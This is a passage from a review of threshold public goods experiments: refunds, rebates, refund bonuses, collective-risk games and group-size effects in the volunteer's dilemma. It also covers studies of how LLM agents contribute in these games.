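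One donor in a refund group gave $250, and nobody else gave more than $100. Without that gift, the difference would be about 11%. The comparison may also understate what a refund can do, because the centre promised the groups without a refund that it would spend their money on its running costs if they missed the target. Those donors had less reason to fear waste than players who lose their contributions outright. But money already raised made a much bigger difference than the refund did. The two groups told that the centre already had 67% of its target gave more than five times as much as the two told that it had 10%.

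### Rebates

A rebate applies only after the group has succeeded. *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (Marks and Croson, 1998) compared three ways to treat contributions above the threshold. Each player in a group of five had 55 tokens per round, and the group needed to contribute 125 in total for a benefit worth 50 to each player. Everyone got a refund if the group fell short. Four groups played 25 rounds under each rule.

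Under the first rule, any excess disappeared, so a player who gave one token too many lost that token. Under the second, players got the excess back in proportion to their contributions. Under the third, the excess provided more of a similar good, and each extra token returned 0.4 to every player, so the giver lost 0.6 but the group gained.

| Treatment of excess | Average total given | Success rate | Rounds with exactly 125 tokens | Individual contributions equal to the fair share |
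|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 124 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Returned in proportion | 125 | 59% | 7% | 28% |
| Spent on more of the good | 138 | 69% | 3% | 7% |

The success rates did not differ significantly, but the rules affected how the groups played. When excess tokens disappeared, players had the strongest reason to aim at exactly 125, and about half of all contributions were the fair share of 25. When excess tokens brought some benefit, groups gave more on average, but their totals varied so much that they still often fell short.

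This pattern also helps explain why two earlier experiments got different results. Bagnoli and McKee's groups of five lost any contributions above the threshold, and they hit it exactly 54% of the time. In Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker's experiment, the excess bought more of the good, and groups at the medium threshold hit it exactly in only 3% of cases. The rate of exact hits is therefore a poor measure for comparing experiments with different rebate rules.

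*Rebate Rules in Threshold Public Good Provision* (Spencer, Swallow and colleagues, 2008) compared the proportional rule with five other ways of returning the excess, in one-shot games with 270 students. Groups reached the threshold under all six. One of the five was a lottery that gave the whole excess to one player, with each player's chance of winning proportional to their contribution. For the same contributions, this lottery and the proportional rule return the same amount to each player on average. But total contributions were close to the good's total value under the proportional rule and more than 30% above it under the lottery. Players seem to have contributed more for the chance of a big prize.

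### Paying contributors when the project fails

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, argued that a refund alone doesn't stop a project from failing because people expect it to. If everyone expects failure, even a small inconvenience, such as walking to the town hall to sign up, is enough to keep them away. Tabarrok proposed that an entrepreneur also pay a bonus to those who signed up if the project fails.

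Under a dominant assurance contract, an entrepreneur asks each member of the group to accept a price. If enough members accept, they pay and the entrepreneur supplies the public good. Otherwise, those who accepted pay nothing and each receive a small payment. If the good is supplied only when everyone accepts, accepting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other players do.

Suppose the contract needs all five players to accept. Each pays 4 if they all do, and those who accepted receive 1 if anyone refuses. If the other four accept, accepting earns 6 and refusing earns 0. If any of them refuses, accepting earns 1 and refusing earns 0. Accepting earns more in both cases, so a player doesn't need to trust the others or predict what they will do.

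The result does not hold when the threshold is three. If three others have accepted, a player earns 10 by refusing and only 6 by accepting. In the equilibria where no player randomizes, exactly three players accept. The good is still supplied, but the players again have to settle which three will pay. Accepting is dominant at any threshold if only those who accept can use the good. That game is an N-player stag hunt in which players who accept are paid if the threshold is missed.

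If everyone must accept, a single refusal, even a mistaken one, stops the project. The entrepreneur also has to know what the good is worth to people to set a price they will accept. Tabarrok analysed a case in which each person's value is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the entrepreneur maximises profit by requiring about half of a large group to accept, at a price that makes success only about 50% likely.

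Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, proposed a bonus for games in which players can contribute any amount. The organiser sets aside a pool of money, and if the project fails, contributors get their money back and share the pool in proportion to what they offered. If the pool is *M*, the total contributed is *C* and a player contributed *x*, that player's bonus is

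(*x* / *C*) × *M*.

With a refund bonus, falling short of the threshold is not an equilibrium, because players can increase their share of the bonus pool by contributing a little more. They compete for the bonus until contributions reach the threshold, and then nobody receives it.

This only works if the pool is not too large. Call the threshold *T* and a player's value for the good *v*. When the total is exactly *T*, the player can make the project fail by contributing slightly less, and would then collect a bonus of about (*x* / *T*) × *M*. The player prefers success only if *v* − *x* is at least that much, which means

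*x* ≤ *v* × *T* / (*T* + *M*).

*Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, 2016) gives this limit in a formal statement of Zubrickas's result. The players' limits can add up to at least *T* only if the pool is no larger than the good's total value minus its cost.

Suppose five players each value a project at 10 and it costs 12, so its net value is 38. With a bonus pool of 8, no player will give more than 6, and many combinations of contributions within that limit add up to 12. With a pool of 38, the limit is 2.40, which is each player's fair share of the cost, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to pay that amount. With a pool of 50, the players would rather the project failed. If each offered 2, they would fall 2 short of the threshold and collect 10 each, while success at the fair share would leave each with 7.60.

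*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first laboratory test of such bonuses. People responded to the incentives as predicted, but with systematic deviations that fit a model in which players usually but not always pick the better option.

### Waiting for the deadline

Zubrickas's result assumes that everyone contributes at once. On a crowdfunding site, people can watch the total grow and choose when to join. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, argue that an ordinary refund bonus then encourages people to wait, because a late contribution earns the same bonus as an early one and others may fund the project in the meantime. If everyone waits, the contributions all arrive in the final moments, when there is no time to correct a shortfall.

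Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested both the problem and a simple solution. Groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each player's private value for the project was between 20 and 100, so the average project was worth 600 to the group. Players could contribute at any time, as often as they liked, and saw each contribution immediately, but they couldn't withdraw their contributions. Two projects ran at the same time, always with different bonus rules.

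All projects offered a refund. Some added a bonus of 20% of a player's contribution, and others paid this bonus only on contributions made in the first minute.

| Rule | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed | Players who gave nothing to a failed project | Average total after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | 22% | 164 |
| 20% bonus at any time | 60.5% | 29 | 8% | 165 |
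| 20% bonus in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 8% | 234 |

Both bonuses significantly raised the success rate. Shortfalls were also smaller, which fits the theory that a bonus should eliminate the equilibria in which people contribute very little.

Players waited when they could earn the bonus at any time. Among projects that got close enough for one player to profitably pay the rest, the typical one reached that point only ten seconds before the deadline. With the early bonus, it did so after about a minute. Even with the last-minute rush, more projects succeeded than with a refund alone.

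The early bonus did not produce a significantly higher success rate than the ordinary bonus. Its clearer advantage is that failed projects cost the organiser less, about 40 experimental dollars in bonuses when only early contributions qualified, compared with about 54 when all did. Cason and colleagues calculate that the extra successes can cover the cost of the bonuses.

Players kept contributing after the first minute, although contributions no longer earned a bonus. Cason and colleagues think this is because players treat early contributions as a sign that the group is cooperating. In the projects with only a refund, players were less likely to contribute in the second minute if the others had given little in the first. Fear of losing money can't explain this, since every player would get a refund if the project failed.

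Other designs reduce the bonus gradually. In Chandra and colleagues' earlier proposal, contributors receive securities that pay out if the project fails, and an early contribution buys more of them than a late one of the same size. Damle and colleagues think this is hard to explain to the public and takes a lot of computation. They suggest adding a small amount to each person's contribution when calculating their share of the pool, and shrinking that amount with each new contributor. For example, it could be 2 for the first contributor, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. They tested their rules in simulations, so the evidence that real people contribute earlier comes mainly from Cason and colleagues' simpler version.

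A bonus paid only when a project fails gives little incentive to players who are confident it will succeed. In *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs*, Damle, Moti and colleagues (2019) note that such a player may free-ride because the project seems certain to go ahead anyway, and propose a separate reward that depends on what players believe about the project's chances.

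### What refunds might do for LLM agents

No experiment appears to have varied refunds, rebates or refund bonuses among LLM agents, so any prediction has to come from the theory and from how agents behave in other threshold games.

The effect of a refund probably depends on why an agent does or doesn't contribute. An agent that always pays its fair share should pay the same amount with a refund, though it would lose less when the group fails. A refund gives more reason to change to an agent that doesn't contribute because it expects the others not to. In self-play, an agent that expects its copies to make the same choice should contribute with or without a refund, because it would get 6 if they all contribute and 0 if none do.

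Partial refunds would be a useful way to test whether agents' choices follow from their stated beliefs. Researchers could increase the refund in steps and ask agents what they expect of the others. In the five-player game, an agent that expects each of the others to contribute with probability 0.2 should start contributing once the refund covers about 75% of its contribution, while an agent that expects 0.8 should not contribute even with a full refund. Researchers would need to word the prompts carefully, since a phrase like "money-back guarantee" might encourage contributions by itself.

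An agent that maximises its average payoff should give the same amount under two of Spencer and colleagues' rebate rules, the lottery and the proportional rebate. If it gave more under the lottery, as the students did, it might have picked up a human taste for big prizes from its training data.

Most games with LLM agents are played in rounds, so an agent might also hold back its contribution until the last round and then find that too many others had done the same. Paying a bonus only for contributions in the first half of the game would be an easy way to test whether agents respond to early rewards as people do.

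## Whether contributions follow the risk of loss

A refund reduces what players lose when their group misses the threshold. In the collective-risk game, they can instead lose everything they have left. The experimenter sets the probability of that loss, so the game can test whether players contribute because of the risk or would contribute anyway.

### People in the collective-risk game

Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players with €40 each had ten rounds to raise €120 for a common fund. If they fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version.

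Half of the groups reached the threshold when the risk was 90%, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. People responded to the risk, but many groups still failed when failure was almost certain to cost them everything. Most groups missed by a small margin, so they contributed nearly the full amount and still faced the risk of losing the rest. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, describe this as the worst possible result.

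These players also had a reason to contribute besides protecting their own money. If a group succeeded, its fund paid for a newspaper advertisement intended to help limit climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later experiment that reused the 90% version as its baseline.

### When the threshold is worth reaching

Let *p* now stand for the probability of losing everything after a failure. The six players have 240 units between them. If they contribute exactly 120, they keep 20 each. If they are going to fall short, they do best by contributing nothing, which leaves each of them 40(1 − *p*) on average. For players who care only about their average payoff, reaching the threshold is therefore worthwhile if

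20 ≥ 40(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ ½.

The same cutoff determines whether self-interested players can reach the target of 120 units. Suppose the group will succeed only if one player contributes *x* units over the game. Contributing leaves that player 40 − *x* for certain, and contributing nothing leaves 40(1 − *p*) on average, so the player will contribute only if *x* ≤ 40*p*. Six players with this limit can raise at most 240*p*, which is less than 120 whenever *p* is below one half.

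| Risk of loss after failure | Average payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everyone pays the fair share | Most that a self-interested player would pay to secure success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| 30% | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| 90% | 4 | 20 | 36 |

Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove that, at any risk below 100%, the game has only two kinds of equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Either contributions total exactly 120 and nobody contributes more than 40*p*, or nobody contributes anything. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium at all of these risk levels because one player with 40 units can't reach 120 alone. At a 90% risk, a group can therefore end up with an average of 4 units each when they could have averaged 20.

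By this standard, Milinski's groups were right not to reach the threshold when the risk of loss was 10%, although they wasted whatever they contributed. The groups that failed to reach it at 90% made an expensive mistake.

When a game has no risk of loss, or when the group has already reached the threshold or can no longer reach it, a contribution only makes the contributor poorer, whatever the other players do. Contributions in these situations are the best evidence that a player isn't weighing what it stands to gain or lose.

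### Five models in self-play

Huynh and colleagues tested five production models in self-play on the same game, with ten games at each risk level from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk (out of 40) | Success rate, all risk levels | Share of attainable payoff lost | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% | Contributing when the risk was below 50% |
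| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% | Contributing when the risk was below 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% | Contributing when the risk was below 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% | Missing the threshold |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% | Contributing past the threshold |

The attainable payoff is the highest average a group could achieve at a given risk *p*, which is 40(1 − *p*) when *p* is below 50% and 20 when it is above.

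Four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at higher risks. GPT-5.6 Luna's agents contributed nothing at zero risk and the fair share of 20 at every risk level from 10% to 100%. Luna's success rate across all 110 games is misleadingly low because it counts the ten zero-risk games as failures, even though contributing nothing was correct in them. At positive risk, Luna succeeded in 77% of games.

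For every model except Grok 4.20, average contributions at nonzero risks below 50% were within 0.2 units of those at risks of 50% or more. Grok's agents contributed 4.4 units more at the higher risks. When Huynh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the same prompt, most of Grok's increase disappeared, so they don't treat it as a real response to risk.

Groups of people reached the threshold much more often when the risk of loss was 90% than when it was 10%, but the models' groups did about equally well at both levels. Claude, Gemini and Grok reached it in all ten games at both levels, Luna in eight at 10% and seven at 90%, and Qwen in none at either. Most of the models reached the threshold more often than people did at both levels. This benefited them at 90%, at least if they didn't overpay, but cost them money at 10%.

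### Three ways to lose

Claude, Gemini and Luna lost money mostly by contributing when the risk was too low to make reaching the threshold worthwhile. This accounts for practically all of Gemini's loss, 83% of Claude's and 63% of Luna's. At a 10% risk, nearly every Gemini agent paid 20 units to avoid an average loss of 4. At a risk of 50% or more, the same behaviour was optimal, and Gemini lost almost nothing.

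Grok's groups usually reached the 120 units by the seventh round, and each agent then contributed another 13 on average. At a 90% risk, its agents contributed 38.2 of their 40 units. They avoided the catastrophe every time but kept only 1.8 units each, while contributing nothing would have left each with 4 on average.

In the first nine rounds, Qwen's agents contributed 2 in 99% of their decisions, which typically brought the pool to 108, exactly on schedule. In the tenth and final round, 95% of them contributed nothing. Qwen's groups missed the threshold in 108 of 110 games, and all of those groups would have reached it if each agent had repeated its ninth-round contribution.

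Qwen's agents seem to have been reacting to the round number. Across all the games with the standard prompt, including some with other partners, they skipped the last round 93% of the time both when their contribution was pivotal and when the others' usual contributions would have been enough. They skipped less often (80%) when the pool was already full and skipping was clearly right.

People also tend to contribute less as a repeated public goods game goes on, but Qwen doesn't fit this pattern well, because it contributed steadily for nine rounds and then suddenly stopped. Other models also miss the human pattern. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that ten of eleven models did not reproduce the human decline in ordinary public goods games. Eight of the eleven were close to people's contributions in the first round, but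 none were in the last.

Luna's failures also came in the last round, but its agents responded to how much was in the pool. They skipped only 2% of the time when their own contribution was pivotal, and 53% of the time when the other five could reach the target by contributing 2 each. The group could usually still succeed if one agent skipped, but often several did. Luna's groups succeeded in 92% of the 99 self-play games in which they entered the last round exactly on schedule, but in only 27% of the 26 in which they were ahead. Being ahead hurt them because each agent's contribution then looked unnecessary, which is the greed problem from the five-player example.

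All 121 self-play groups that failed at positive risk were on or ahead of schedule after nine rounds, so an experiment that stopped then would have missed their failures.

### Changing the prompt

The standard prompt's loaded wording and two hints at an equal split might have produced these contributions by themselves. Huynh and colleagues changed these features in separate self-play experiments.

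Deleting the hints did not significantly lower any model's average contribution. Gemini's agents still almost always paid exactly 2 per round, an amount that is easy to work out from the threshold. Luna's average stayed the same, but the share of its agents that paid 2 in every round fell from 83% to 56%. Deleting the hints raised contributions from Qwen's and Grok's agents. Qwen's nearly doubled their contributions, from 18.4 to 34.8 units, and almost all of Grok's gave their full 40.

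Without the hint, Qwen's groups reached the threshold in all 30 games, compared with none of the 30 games that kept it. But their average payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 because they contributed far more than needed. The success rate alone would therefore give a misleading picture of the effect of removing the hint.

Huynh and colleagues next removed the loaded wording but kept the equal-split hints. They renamed the climate account a "shared account", dropped the word "must", and no longer mentioned a disaster or called the game a social dilemma. Another version kept this neutral wording but began by telling the agent that it was in a paid experiment and that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Each number in the table is the average contribution across ten games.

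| Model | Zero risk, standard prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, own payoff stated as the goal | 10% risk, own payoff | 90% risk, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

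At zero risk, the neutral wording made little difference, but stating the goal nearly eliminated contributions from Claude's and Gemini's agents and greatly reduced those from Qwen's. Grok's agents still gave almost everything.

Stating the goal was much less effective when the risk of loss was above zero. Claude's and Gemini's agents contributed the fair share at 10% risk, where a player who cares only about average cash should contribute nothing. Luna was the only model whose contributions rose from a low level at 10% to the fair share at 90%. The 7.7 units it contributed at 10% were wasted, since none of those groups reached the threshold. Qwen's agents contributed a little more at 90% than at 10%, but never enough to reach the threshold.

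Without a stated goal, some agents may have assumed that their job was to help the group reach its target. That would fit Claude's and Gemini's behaviour at zero risk. But Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the goal, a selfish one, so they can't tell whether the agents needed a goal or needed permission to be selfish. Telling the agents to maximise the group's total payoff would help separate these explanations, because at zero risk that goal also requires contributing nothing.

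Other changes to the wording affected how groups failed more than how much most models contributed. Two paraphrases of the whole prompt, and a setting that makes replies less random, moved the averages of Claude, Gemini, Luna and Qwen by at most one unit. But under one paraphrase, Grok's contributions fell from 35.1 to 20.6, close to the fair share. The share of Qwen's agents that skipped the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across the prompts. A developer who tested only one prompt could easily mistake such a failure for a fixed trait of the model.

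### Knowing the better choice and not making it

The agents might have contributed at low risk because they couldn't work out what paid best. To check this, Huynh and colleagues ran 150 more games with the standard prompt and questioned one agent per game in rounds 1, 5 and 10. They asked each question in a separate call to the model and kept the answers out of the game.

Eight of the ten questions were about rules printed in the prompt, such as the size of the threshold, and all five models answered these correctly. Another question was whether an agent gets more cash on average by paying 2 every round in a group that succeeds or by paying nothing all game in a group that fails. Paying nothing gives more when the risk is 10%, paying 2 per round gives more when it is 90%, and the two are equal at 50%.

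Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. When the risk was 10%, 97% of these three models' answers in rounds 1 and 5 favoured paying nothing. But the same agents paid an average of 20.1 units over the game at that risk, and 20.3 units when the risk was 90%.

Qwen always answered that contributing nothing was better, whatever the risk, but the agents that were asked always contributed 18 units. Grok answered correctly 46% of the time. In the first round it also favoured contributing nothing at every risk level, but it then contributed more than any other model.

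This is good evidence that a model's stated view of the payoffs is a poor guide to how it will play, but it doesn't prove that the agents knew their best move. The question describes two finished outcomes, while an agent choosing a move must consider what the others will do. This difference shouldn't matter much at a 10% risk. A self-interested player would pay at most 4 units to secure success, so even an agent that expects the other five to pay their fair shares should contribute nothing.

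The format of the replies may matter more. The request for a move ends by telling agents to output only the decision. The questions require a final answer line with nothing after it, which leaves agents more room to work through the problem first. Huynh and colleagues suggest that agents may calculate when asked a question but fall back on a default when asked to act. Asking for the same amount of written reasoning in both cases would be a simple way to test whether the format matters.

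### What could explain the contributions

Risk aversion is the most obvious defence of contributing at low risk. A cautious player may prefer 20 units for certain to a gamble that pays more on average but could leave nothing. Economists often describe such caution with a number γ. A player with γ = 0 cares only about the average, and a higher γ means more caution. In the standard formula for values below 1, the player compares 20^(1−γ) with (1 − *p*) × 40^(1−γ), and prefers the certain 20 if

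γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1 / (1 − *p*)).

At a 10% risk, this requires a γ of at least 0.85, which Huynh and colleagues consider strong risk aversion. With a γ of 1 or more, ending up with nothing is infinitely bad, so the player would contribute 20 units to avoid any risk of it, however small. A very cautious player could therefore contribute the same amount at 10% and at 90%, even if it answered the question about average cash correctly.

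Risk aversion cannot justify contributing at zero risk, where the choice is between 20 units for certain and 40 units for certain. It could still account for Luna's behaviour, and for Claude's and Gemini's once the prompt stated the goal, because all three then contributed almost nothing at zero risk, and Claude and Gemini contributed a full share at 10%. Luna's drop to 7.7 units under the stated goal is harder to explain this way. An experiment in which the catastrophe left each player a few units would help test this explanation, because losing would no longer be infinitely bad.

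Concern for the other players doesn't explain contributions at zero risk either. Nobody gets back the money in the pool, and the others keep their savings whether or not the group succeeds, so a perfectly altruistic agent would contribute nothing. Most of the models went on contributing when the "climate account" was presented as only a shared account. This suggests that they weren't contributing just because they imagined the account did some good outside the game, as the fund did in Milinski's experiment.

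The equal split fits the evidence better. An equal share, 2 per round, is also the middle of the three allowed amounts. An agent that contributes its share without considering whether the threshold is worth reaching will contribute 20 units at every risk level. Gemini's agents contributed exactly 20 units in 99.7% of cases. Grok's agents, and Qwen's without the hint, contributed far more than an equal share, so this explanation doesn't fit them. In games with the standard prompt, including ones with other partners, the best simple predictor of a Grok agent's move was its previous move, which it repeated 86% of the time.

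Huynh and colleagues also trained a small statistical model to predict each AI model's moves from the game's history and the risk level. It got between 87% and 99% of each AI model's moves right, and leaving out the risk level made practically no difference to its accuracy.

Agents may sometimes contribute to a full pool because they miscalculate the total, but the total isn't too hard to work out. In the last round, Claude's agents contributed nothing 89% of the time if the pool was already full and only 12% of the time if it wasn't. Grok's agents almost always contributed in both cases. Including the total in the prompt would show how much of Grok's excess contributions come from arithmetic errors. Such errors can't explain contributions at zero risk, where the total doesn't matter.

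Another possibility is that companies' training encourages models to do their share unless told otherwise. Huynh and colleagues mention this as a hypothesis, but they can't test it with their data on moves.

The results come from only five models, each from a different company, chosen as the kind that developers might run in large numbers. Most are small or answer without a separate reasoning stage, and stronger reasoning models may respond more to the risk. Ten games per condition is also too few to measure success rates precisely, since a model that succeeds 75% of the time would win all ten about 6% of the time. The finding that contributions changed little with risk is better supported, because it holds across eleven risk levels and most of the prompts, and risk also made little difference when the same models played with scripted partners.

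### Port of Mars

Real groups rarely know the exact probability of a disaster. *Port of Mars*, a game about a settlement on Mars, is closer to their situation. Five players share a "system health" score that starts at 100 and falls by 25 every round. Each round, every player divides ten blocks of time between restoring health, at one point per block, and earning personal points. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise, the player with the most personal points wins.

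Random events, such as dust storms, can do further damage. The players draw one event per round when health is high, two when it falls below 65 and three when it falls below 35. They don't know in advance what the events could be. Keeping health steady takes 25 blocks a round, or half of everyone's time, before counting any damage from events. Players can also claim points from certain cards, but doing so lowers the settlement's health.

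Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, report 41 games played by university students, of which 15 ended in survival. In eight games, software replaced players who dropped out. Excluding those games, 11 of 33 ended in survival. Contributions rose with the danger, but only up to a point. Players invested most when health was around 50, less when it was high, and also less when it was very low, perhaps because the group had given up. Groups that went on to fail didn't increase their investments after costly events.

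According to a survey before the game, members of surviving groups cared somewhat more about other people's payoffs. Those groups also chatted more. Their members were no more risk-averse than members of failed groups, so at least in this game, risk aversion doesn't explain which groups of people protected themselves.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had LLM agents play nine rounds of the game. All five players ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, with prompts that gave them different attitudes to other players' payoffs, from competitive to altruistic. The settlement survived in 81% of games. The most competitive agent spent about 3 blocks per round on health and finished with 10 points on average, while the most altruistic spent about 7 blocks and finished with 4 points.

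The higher survival rate suggests that these agents were more cooperative than the students, even though some of the agents had instructions to be competitive. The comparison is loose, however, because the agents had nothing to win, while the students were playing in a tournament with a $1,000 prize. Only students who scored well in a surviving group could advance.

It is also hard to tell whether the agents were responding to danger. Slumbers and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt in which a player spends 8 on health when the port is in trouble and 1 or 2 when it is doing well. An agent that spent more when the port was in trouble might only have been copying these examples. The main results compare personalities, not levels of danger. Losing health was harmful in every version of the game, so there is no equivalent of the zero-risk test.

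Slumbers and colleagues also tested whether agents given a worldview behaved like people who hold it. They gave agents short descriptions of four cultural types, which differ in how much they value hierarchy and individual achievement. The four types of agent ranked in the same order as the four types of people in how often they used the harmful cards. But agents described as community-minded spent about twice as much on health as those described as individualists, while health spending didn't differ significantly among the four types of people. The agents may have followed their descriptions more literally than people follow their worldviews.

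The authors ran only two of the four checks they consider necessary for treating agents as stand-ins for people. They had no human chat logs to compare with the agents' messages, and they postponed testing whether readers could infer an agent's personality from its behaviour.

The agents held a planning meeting every round. Without it, survival fell from 81% to 71%, and most of the agents spent significantly less on health. A single call to the model wrote everyone's lines with all five personalities in view, so the meetings were not quite conversations. When a leader was named openly, the survival rate was about 83%, hardly higher than with no leader. When only the leader knew about the role, or everyone except the leader did, the rate was about 67%. Groups also survived less often under altruistic leaders. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that altruists were already giving nearly all they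 could, while a competitive leader could urge the others to spend more while contributing little itself.

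## Group size

The experiments on risk used groups of five or six. A larger group has more potential contributors, but each has less influence on the outcome and may find it harder to tell what the others are doing. Whether a larger group does better or worse depends largely on how the threshold changes with group size.

### What changes as a group grows

If the five-player game, which needs three contributors, gains more players, the threshold could stay at three or at 60% of the group. For both cases, the table gives the highest chance a player can have of being pivotal if everyone contributes with the same probability. Contributing can be worthwhile only if the cost, as a share of the benefit, is no higher than this chance.

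| Players | Three contributors needed | 60% of the group needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

With a fixed threshold of three, if the other agents all contribute with the same probability, the highest possible chance that one agent's contribution is decisive never falls below 0.27. If contributing costs less than 27% of the benefit, there is a symmetric equilibrium with some contributions in a group of any size. With a threshold proportional to group size, that chance falls towards zero as the group grows, so even a small cost eventually rules out such an equilibrium.

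However, Nöldeke and Peña prove that even with a fixed threshold, adding players lowers each player's chance of contributing, the group's chance of success and the average payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium. With a benefit of 10, a cost of 3 and three contributors needed, the success rate falls from 78% with five players to 48% with ten and 43% with eleven. With twelve, a player's chance of being pivotal can no longer reach 0.3, the ratio of cost to benefit, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. In their own example, with six contributors needed and a cost of one fifth of the benefit, this happens once the group has more than 22 players.

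If every member has to contribute, each needs more trust in the others as the group grows. When contributing costs 4 and success brings a benefit of 10, contributing is worthwhile only if each of the others contributes with a probability of at least 0.80 in a group of five, 0.90 in a group of ten and 0.99 in a group of 100.

Individual behaviour is also harder to see in larger groups. If players learn only how many others contributed, one player who stops contributing changes that count by a quarter of its maximum in a group of five, but by only 0.4% in a group of 256. In the larger group, other players would therefore find it almost impossible to notice someone holding back to punish free-riders or contributing to set an example. Listing every player's moves would solve this, but a record of ten rounds with 100 players has 1,000 entries for an LLM agent to read.

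### The volunteer's dilemma

The effect of size is easiest to calculate in the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough. Suppose each of *n* players volunteers with probability *p*. Volunteering earns *B* − *c* for certain. Holding back earns *B* unless none of the other *n* − 1 players volunteers. The two choices are worth the same when

(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*B*.

The left side is the chance that none of the others volunteers, so in equilibrium this chance is the same for any group size. Everyone would rather free-ride if it were lower and volunteer if it were higher. To keep it constant, each player has to volunteer less often in a larger group.

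The group fails if none of the others volunteers and the remaining player doesn't either. Multiplying by another 1 − *p* gives the chance that nobody volunteers:

(*c*/*B*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If volunteering costs 40% of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| Players | Chance that each player volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
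| 10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

In theory, a group of 100 is more likely than a pair to end up without a volunteer. Each player's average payoff is *B* − *c* at every group size, because volunteering earns that amount. But a larger group wastes more potential payoff in total, because a single volunteer would give the full benefit to more other members.

### Do people volunteer less in larger groups?

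In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people in groups of 2 to 12 volunteered less often as the group grew, as predicted. The share of groups without a volunteer also fell, although it was predicted to rise.

Goeree and colleagues explain this by proposing that people choose partly at random. If every player volunteers at least 10% of the time, whether by mistake or out of generosity, the chance that nobody volunteers is at most 35% in a group of 10 and 1.5% in a group of 40. In the equilibrium, players in large groups volunteer extremely rarely, and a little randomness is enough to prevent that.

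In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups. Her 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia each made one decision, knowing the exact size of their group. Every member received €10 if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The predictions in the table come from the formulas above.

| Group size | Cost | People who volunteered | Predicted | Groups with a volunteer | Predicted |
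|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 31% | 29% | 67% | 65% |
| 3 | €8 | 20% | 11% | 41% | 28% |
| 15 | €5 | 20% | 5% | 100% | 52% |
| 15 | €8 | 11% | 2% | 100% | 21% |
| 39 | €5 | 23% | 2% | 100% | 51% |
| 39 | €8 | 23% | 0.6% | 100% | 20% |
| About 100 | €5 | 21% | 0.7% | 100% | 50% |
| About 100 | €8 | 18% | 0.2% | 100% | 20% |

People volunteered somewhat less in groups of 15 than in groups of three, but the rate didn't fall further in larger groups. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. There were only six groups of 15 at each cost and one of each larger size, but the volunteering rates are based on many independent decisions. If 20% of people volunteer, a group of 39 has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of having no volunteer.

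The large groups reliably had a volunteer, but they also made unnecessary contributions. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 when one contribution would have been enough. The group still earned 90% of its possible maximum, while groups of three at the same cost earned only 61% on average because a third of them had no volunteer.

In *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, a paper on how voters learn facts, Ginzburg (2025) reviews the literature and also concludes that experiments support the prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but typically not the prediction that larger groups succeed less often. He suggests that contributing may take some effort, such as remembering to do it, so even a player who wants to volunteer sometimes fails to. Under that assumption, group success can rise or fall with group size.

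### Human groups that need more than one contributor

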